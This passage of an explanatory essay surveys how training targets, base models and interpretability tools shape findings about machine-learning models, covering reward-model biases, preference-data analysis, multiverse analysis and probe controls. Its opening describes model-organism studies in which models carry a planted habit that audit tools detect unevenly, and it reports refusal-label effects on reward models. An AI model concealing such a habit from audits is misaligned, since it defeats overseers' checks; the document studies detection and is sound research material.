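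In their online summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers say they suspect that the models may also behave differently in ways that one rate doesn't capture. For the October revision, they trained 96 student models on the answers of teachers with the habit, always starting the student from the base model its teacher didn't use. Some teachers had the habit only because their prompt instructed them to. Activation oracles read the students of these teachers more easily than the students of trained ones. A student learns only from its teacher's answers, so this suggests that the answers differed even though the teachers had similar rates. Some students of instructed teachers also showed the habit more often on unrelated prompts, up to 3.2% of the time.

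The study shows that two models can pass the same behavioural test even though a tool finds the habit easily in one and barely in the other. A tool's failure to find something is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned it, unless the tool has worked on models trained in a similar way.

### Every one-word answer under ten reward models

Reward models are simpler to inspect, because anyone can give them an answer and read the score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. Scores learned from comparisons have no common zero, as seen with HelpSteer2, but comparing rankings within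 one prompt avoids this problem.

All ten models are designed to predict which answers people prefer, and nine were among the top twenty on RewardBench at the time, but their rankings of words differed greatly. Of two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

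The models also tended to overvalue common tokens, and some gave very low scores to words for groups such as Jews and Black people. Christian and colleagues suggest that these low scores could be a side effect of training for harmlessness. If such words often appear in hateful answers that raters reject, a reward model can learn to score the words themselves low. The flaw would then come from the training target, but the token search can't confirm this because it doesn't examine the training data.

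### Preferences inherited from the base model

A developer normally makes a reward model by training an existing language model further. In the 2025 data, whether that starting model was Gemma or Llama accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently any two reward models ranked tokens. This figure is rough because the data covered only ten models, several from the same developers, and the remaining 73% isn't all due to the preference data.

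Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined the difference more systematically, using word lists compiled by psychologists and 54 versions of the question. For questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

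To find where this came from, they compared the original language models. RLHF in effect multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. We can therefore treat any two language models as if RLHF had turned the first into the second, and work out the reward that would have done so. Apart from a constant for each prompt, this reward is proportional to log q − log p, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models give to an answer.

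Used directly, this formula mostly picks out nonsense. If one model gives a meaningless token a chance of one in a trillion and the other one in a billion, the log difference is 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore weight the difference by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The score for going from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model was highest for "Freedom" out of about 85,000 tokens, and second lowest for "Love", just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models tested. The preference therefore existed before anyone trained a reward model.

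They also trained their own reward models from both base models, using identical preference data and settings. The difference remained, and they call it "surprisingly durable" across different sources and amounts of data. The training targets can't have caused the difference, because they were the same for both models.

This doesn't mean preference data has little influence in general. Few preference pairs are likely to contain one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so the labels provide little information about how to rank them, and the ranking depends mostly on the base model's tendencies. The next study raises a related objection, that it is unclear how the token results extend to realistic prompts.

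### Reading traits from the labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for traits in the preference data itself, before anyone trains a reward model or chatbot on it. Their method has three steps:

1. They convert both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using about four of 32 features.
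2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it predicts the feature on other pairs.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The first two steps don't use the labels. They show what a dataset could measure. Annotators can't express a preference about something that never differs between two answers, so the way a developer generates answers limits the target before any labeling begins. For example, the datasets PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which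 was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content.

The third step shows what the annotators preferred. In data from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets, as many do, trains on labels that partly contradict each other.

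Across seven datasets, predictions from the features beat guessing by about two thirds as much as a trained reward model did. In Community Alignment, 60% of the reasons annotators wrote matched at least one feature active in the pair of answers, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. But Movva and colleagues warn that a feature can predict the votes without causing them. In Community Alignment, answers that stress sustainability do 34 points worse, apparently because the subject was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, including where it is relevant.

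They also tested whether the refusal labels affect a trained model. They took up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which people had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained the same kind of reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), with no significant loss elsewhere. Ivison and colleagues had found that a chatbot's safety score collapsed after training on Arena data, and these labels are a likely reason for that.

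The same votes determine Arena's ranking of chatbots. When the researchers applied the swap to the ranking, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points.

### Target, base model or tool

When two models look different inside, the cause may be the training target, the base model or the interpretability tool. The label swap is the strongest evidence that the target matters, because it changed only the labels and kept the same base model and test. The strongest evidence for the base model comes from the experiment with identical preference data.

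How the tool is applied can affect the score as much as the training method does. The submarine model trained only on transcripts scored 0.687 with the logit lens at layer 15, but 0.003 at layer 14. Without a reference model to subtract, its layer-15 score was 0.00001. Subtracting a different reference model also changed many logit-lens scores greatly, although the model under study was the same. A real chatbot may have no suitable reference model, so an auditor's results could be closer to the low score obtained without one.

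Some tools can also detect structure that training didn't create. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that scores for how well a written description of a feature matches its activations can be similar for a trained network and one with random weights, so a feature can score well without having been learned. Even a feature that training did create may not affect the output, as with the merged image classes.

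The most important explanation probably depends on the question. Arena's labels contain many votes about refusals, so they can strongly affect how a reward model scores refusals. They contain little about "love" and "freedom" as one-word answers, so the base model has more influence on those scores. For a planted habit that all the models show, the training recipe and the interpretability tool matter more.

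The three also interact, so we can't simply divide a difference among them. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, whether the recipes kept the same ranking when the base model changed depended on both the tool and the habit. A figure such as the 27% for the base model would therefore probably change with different reward models or a different question.

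## How to test whether a finding depends on the target

The experiment with swapped refusal labels suggests a general test for any constructed target: change the rule, keep the rest of the training fixed, and see whether the finding changes. The full test has six steps:

1. Keep the raw records, so that other targets remain possible.
2. List every setting in the construction rule.
3. Build several defensible targets from the same records.
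4. Train models on each target, using the same seeds for all of them.
5. Compare predictions, probe results and explanations across targets, and set the differences against those between seeds.
6. Score every model on labels from the other rules and, where possible, on the raw records.

A finding depends on the target if it changes more between targets than between seeds. If it stays the same, it could still change with a target the researchers didn't try. None of the steps can show which target is right.

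### Building the alternatives

The first step is to list the settings used to build the target, including defaults that nobody consciously chose, such as the time windows in a sepsis label. This list shows where a finding might be fragile. Checking whether it is fragile requires rebuilding the target with different settings, and someone who has only the finished labels can't do that. Argilla could rebuild UltraFeedback's pairs because the ratings behind them still existed.

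The third step follows a method from psychology called multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis on every data set a reasonable researcher might have built from the same records. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) demonstrated it in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, using two surveys of 275 and 502 women. The original researchers had reported that fertility affected religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships. To test this, they had to classify women by fertility and relationship status, based on dates and survey answers. Different papers from the same research group had counted days 6 to 14, 7 to 14, 8 to 14 or 9 to 17 of the menstrual cycle as fertile. Women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" could count as single, in a relationship, or neither.

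Together with three other choices, this gave 180 combinations for the first survey. Steegen and colleagues dropped 60 of them as inconsistent because those combinations used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to date their next period. The published p-value was 0.012, but only 7 of the remaining 120 data sets gave a value below 0.05, and we would expect about 6 if there were no effect.

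In the second survey, 88 of 210 data sets gave a significant result for religiosity. For social attitudes, the result depended largely on how the ambiguous group was classified. The effect was significant in nearly every data set that counted the group as single, and in none that counted it as in a relationship. A clearer survey question would have removed that choice and reduced the 120 combinations to 40.

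Researchers have since applied the method to other fields. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) repeated one study's analysis in 3,072 ways. Only six reproduced all four original outcomes, and about a third reversed at least one trend. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) re-analyzes a study that took its labels from the machine-learning model with the highest accuracy score. It repeats the study's later statistics with the labels from every candidate model.

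Such counts depend on which options someone listed, as Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, so 7 out of 120 doesn't mean that the effect has a 6% chance of being real. They also warn that similar data sets can make a result look robust. In the opening example, cuts at 56, 60 and 65 all produce the same labels, so a researcher who tried only those three would find perfect agreement. The researcher can avoid this mistake by measuring, before training anything, how much the targets differ.

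### Matched seeds

For each seed, the models for all targets should start from the same weights and receive the same data in the same order, as in the experiment with shuffled speech clusters. The researcher then compares the models within each seed. If the targets have different numbers of classes, the output layers can't start from the same weights, but the rest of the network can.

With three seeds, the comparison can detect only a large or very consistent effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the average difference extends about 2.5 standard deviations of the differences to either side. It extends about 1.2 standard deviations with five seeds and 0.7 with ten.

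Too few seeds can also make a fragile finding look stable, because a non-significant difference is not evidence that two targets give the same result. In an equivalence test, researchers state in advance the largest difference they would ignore, and claim equivalence only if the confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) examines how many runs such a claim needs, using an image network trained from 1,000 seeds and 25 pretraining runs of the language model BERT, all with the same fine-tuning seed. The variance across the BERT runs was within 20% of that in a larger collection of 125 runs that also varied this seed, so the extra runs would have added little.

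Some of the apparent spread between seeds may come from the test instead of the training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studies difficulty labels based on how often a model solves each prompt during reinforcement learning. Many prompts changed label from one training run to another, but testing a single trained model twice, with newly sampled answers, produced about 81% as much disagreement. Most of the changes affected prompts close to the threshold, where one or two more correct answers are enough to change the label. Testing one model twice takes little compute and shows how much of the spread doesn't come from training.

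The same study compares the effect of the seed with that of the construction rule. Labels from any single run produced a set of 145 to 150 prompts. When the rule excluded a prompt only if all five runs had marked it as earning no reward, the set grew to 228.

### Scoring each model on the other labels

The three perfect models from the opening example show why the sixth step is necessary. In this table, the four combinations of A and B are equally common. The last column is the share of the variance in the score Y that each model's yes-or-no answers explain.

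| Model | Labels from cut at 50 | Labels from cut at 60 | Labels from cut at 80 | Variance in Y explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 100% | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| B alone | 75% | 100% | 75% | 80% |
| A and B | 50% | 75% | 100% | 60% |

Studies that train and test a model with the same rule miss the disagreement between rules, which appears when the training and test rules differ. For example, "A or B" and "A and B" give different answers whenever exactly one feature is present, which is half the time.

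These percentages should be compared with a baseline, because a model that always predicted "no" would score 75% on the labels from the cut at 80, the same as "B alone". Kappa, the measure of agreement from the HelpSteer2 section, corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is 0.5 for the two pairs of rules that agree on 75% of cases and 0.2 for the pair that agrees on 50%.

Since these models make no errors, each cross-score equals the agreement between two sets of labels, which anyone can count without training a model. Real models can score lower than this agreement because they make mistakes, or higher if they have averaged out noise in their training labels.

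The last column gives a reason to prefer the cut at 60 if the whole score matters, but not if the goal is to find only the highest scorers. Cross-scoring also shows which descriptions hold for all three models. "A is irrelevant" is true of one model, but in all three, adding B sometimes changes a no to a yes and never a yes to a no. Together, the three targets contain information that each one lacks, because adding up each case's three labels gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is the original order of the scores.

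### Multi-target multiplicity

When a model ranks people for a limited number of places, accuracy matters less than who gets a place. Watson-Daniels and colleagues measure how much this depends on the target. They start with a single target and its best model, h₀. The Rashomon set contains every model h whose loss L is almost as low:

L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε

Here ε is a small tolerance. Single-target ambiguity is the share of people selected by h₀ whom at least one other model in the set would leave out.

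For several targets, they train one model on each, put the predictions on a common scale and average them:

ŷ = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + … + αₖŷₖ

The weights α can't be negative and add up to 1. Multi-target ambiguity is the share of people whose selection depends on the weights.

Suppose there is one place for a patient and two targets for choosing who gets it. Patient 1 scores 2 on the first target and 0 on the second, patient 2 scores 0 and 2, and patient 3 scores 1.2 on both. Ranking by the first target alone selects patient 1, and ranking by the second selects patient 2. Averaging the two targets with equal weights selects patient 3, whose average is 1.2, compared with 1.0 for each of the others. Comparing only the two original targets would therefore miss that patient 3 could be selected.

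Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied these measures to the US programme that used predicted cost to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had earlier compared the programme's scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019). At the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Removing that disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 2019 comparison was in effect a cross-score, because it tested a model trained to predict cost against a different target, illness.

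The later study used a partly synthetic version of the data and trained a separate model for each of three targets: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. Each model selected the 3% of patients it ranked at highest risk. For each outcome, the share that the selected patients accounted for differed by less than 5 percentage points between models, but the share of selected patients who were Black differed by more than 10. The choice of target would have looked unimportant to anyone who checked only the usual measures of performance.

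Single-target ambiguity was just above 1% for chronic conditions and slightly above 2% for total costs, while multi-target ambiguity was nearly 5%. The single-target formula divides by the number of selected patients and the multi-target formula by the number of all patients, so the gap would probably be wider with a common denominator. Even so, when the programme had places for 10% of patients, more than half of those places went to the same patients whatever the weights.

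Adding models can raise ambiguity but never lower it, as with the share of changed cell fates. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also reports discrepancy, the largest share of cases on which any single pair of models disagrees. If four models each differ from a fifth on a separate 5% of cases, ambiguity is 20% but discrepancy is only 10%.

Albini and colleagues also show that comparing predictions one at a time can miss differences in the shape of a forecast. Two forecasts may be equally far apart on each day, yet one rises while the other falls. Across 19 kinds of network and 11 datasets, disagreement about shape was largely unrelated to disagreement at individual time points. All the models in each comparison had the same target, so researchers should expect some disagreement about shape even before they change the target.

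### Random labels as a control for probes

A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "love" might always count as a preposition. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

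The table shows accuracy in percent for probes on ELMo, an early language model. For the last row, the researchers fed ELMo's basic word representations through an untrained network.

| Activations | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| First layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
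| Second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is no better than the linear one on real labels but far better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes on the second layer have slightly lower accuracy than probes on the first but higher selectivity, probably because individual words are harder to recognise in the second layer. The same could happen when researchers compare targets. If one target leads a network to preserve word identity better, a probe for parts of speech might become more accurate even though the network has learned no more grammar.

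*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the control an unnaturally simple memorisation task, because a word's random label never changes, even though the same word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. Selectivity therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, so a difference in selectivity between two targets is hard to interpret without the accuracies on both real and random labels, and the same measurements on an untrained copy of the network.

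More recent work designs the control around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success or failure from a language model's activations at different positions in a text. Success is more common at some positions than others, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

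*Refit the Probe* (2026) combines random-label controls with a change of target. It compares small sequence models trained to report either content or size. In the second layer of a transformer, a linear probe scored 0.961 when the model was trained on content and 0.560 when it was trained on one version of size. A more flexible probe scored 0.969 and 0.525, so the linear probe's simplicity does not explain the gap.

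### Comparing explanations

Explanations need a further baseline because they can change with the tool's settings, as the logit-lens scores did. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured this for circuits, the sets of connections in a network that researchers think produce a behaviour. Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences with the right person's name. He varied seven settings, using only options from published implementations, and applied a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about how the network works.

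Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two chosen at random from those 7,561 gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common (28%) attributed it to late layers. Fixing the metric for evaluating circuits reduced the disagreement to 59%, but fixing the seed, which here only selected the test prompts, hardly changed it.

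Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the tool did find some real structure. But all of this variation came from one network with one training target. If researchers train two models on different targets and explain each with different settings, they can't tell which change altered the explanation. They should apply the same range of settings to every model and compare explanations within each setting. Mahale tested only one small model on one task, so we don't know how large the problem is elsewhere.

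### Cost and the choice of targets

If training a large model several times for each target costs too much, cheaper tests can still answer parts of the question.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Build the other labels and count the changes | How many labels depend on the rule | Whether a model would change |
| Score the existing model on the other labels | Whether its reported accuracy depends on the rule | What training on those labels would produce |
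| Freeze the network and retrain only its output layer | Whether its activations are good enough for another target | Whether another target would have produced similar activations |
| Retrain a smaller model | Whether the rule can affect this kind of model | Whether the effect persists at full size |
| Retrain only on the two most different targets | Whether the finding changes between them | What happens with targets in between |

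A change in one of the last two tests is more informative than no change. If a conclusion reverses between two defensible targets, it depends on the target, whatever happens with other targets. A conclusion that stays the same in a small model could still change in a larger one. When there are too many combinations to run them all, Short and colleagues suggest running a sample and using machine learning to predict the rest.

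Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that with linear regression, a weighted average of the predictions for several targets equals the prediction from a model trained on the same weighted average of those targets. If a score combines three targets, three trained models are therefore enough to test every possible weighting. This doesn't work for most neural networks, or when the rule for building the target includes a cutoff.

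A harder objection is that someone has to decide which targets are defensible, and could leave out the ones that spoil a result or add poor ones to make a rival's result look fragile. Steegen and colleagues accept that the choice is subjective, but argue that reporting a single target is more misleading. Registering the list before training prevents researchers from adjusting it afterwards, though registering only one target would not test whether the result is robust. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes asking many people for options, which makes it harder for one team to omit inconvenient targets, but people from the same field may still share the same habits.

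A list of targets compiled in good faith can still include some that measure different things. Short and colleagues distinguish between defensible options, which a reviewer would accept individually, and equivalent ones, which researchers can swap without changing the question. Two reasonable time windows for the same definition of sepsis may be equivalent. Health costs and chronic conditions measure different things, so a difference between models trained to predict them doesn't show that either model is unstable.

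Sometimes a decision determines the target. A hospital that has to report sepsis under a particular definition should train and test on that definition, even if another gives a different result. Steegen and colleagues agree that variation across options tells us nothing when one is clearly right. But a target that is right for one decision may be wrong for another. Cost is a sensible target for planning a health system's budget, but a model that predicted cost did harm when the system used it to decide who needed care.
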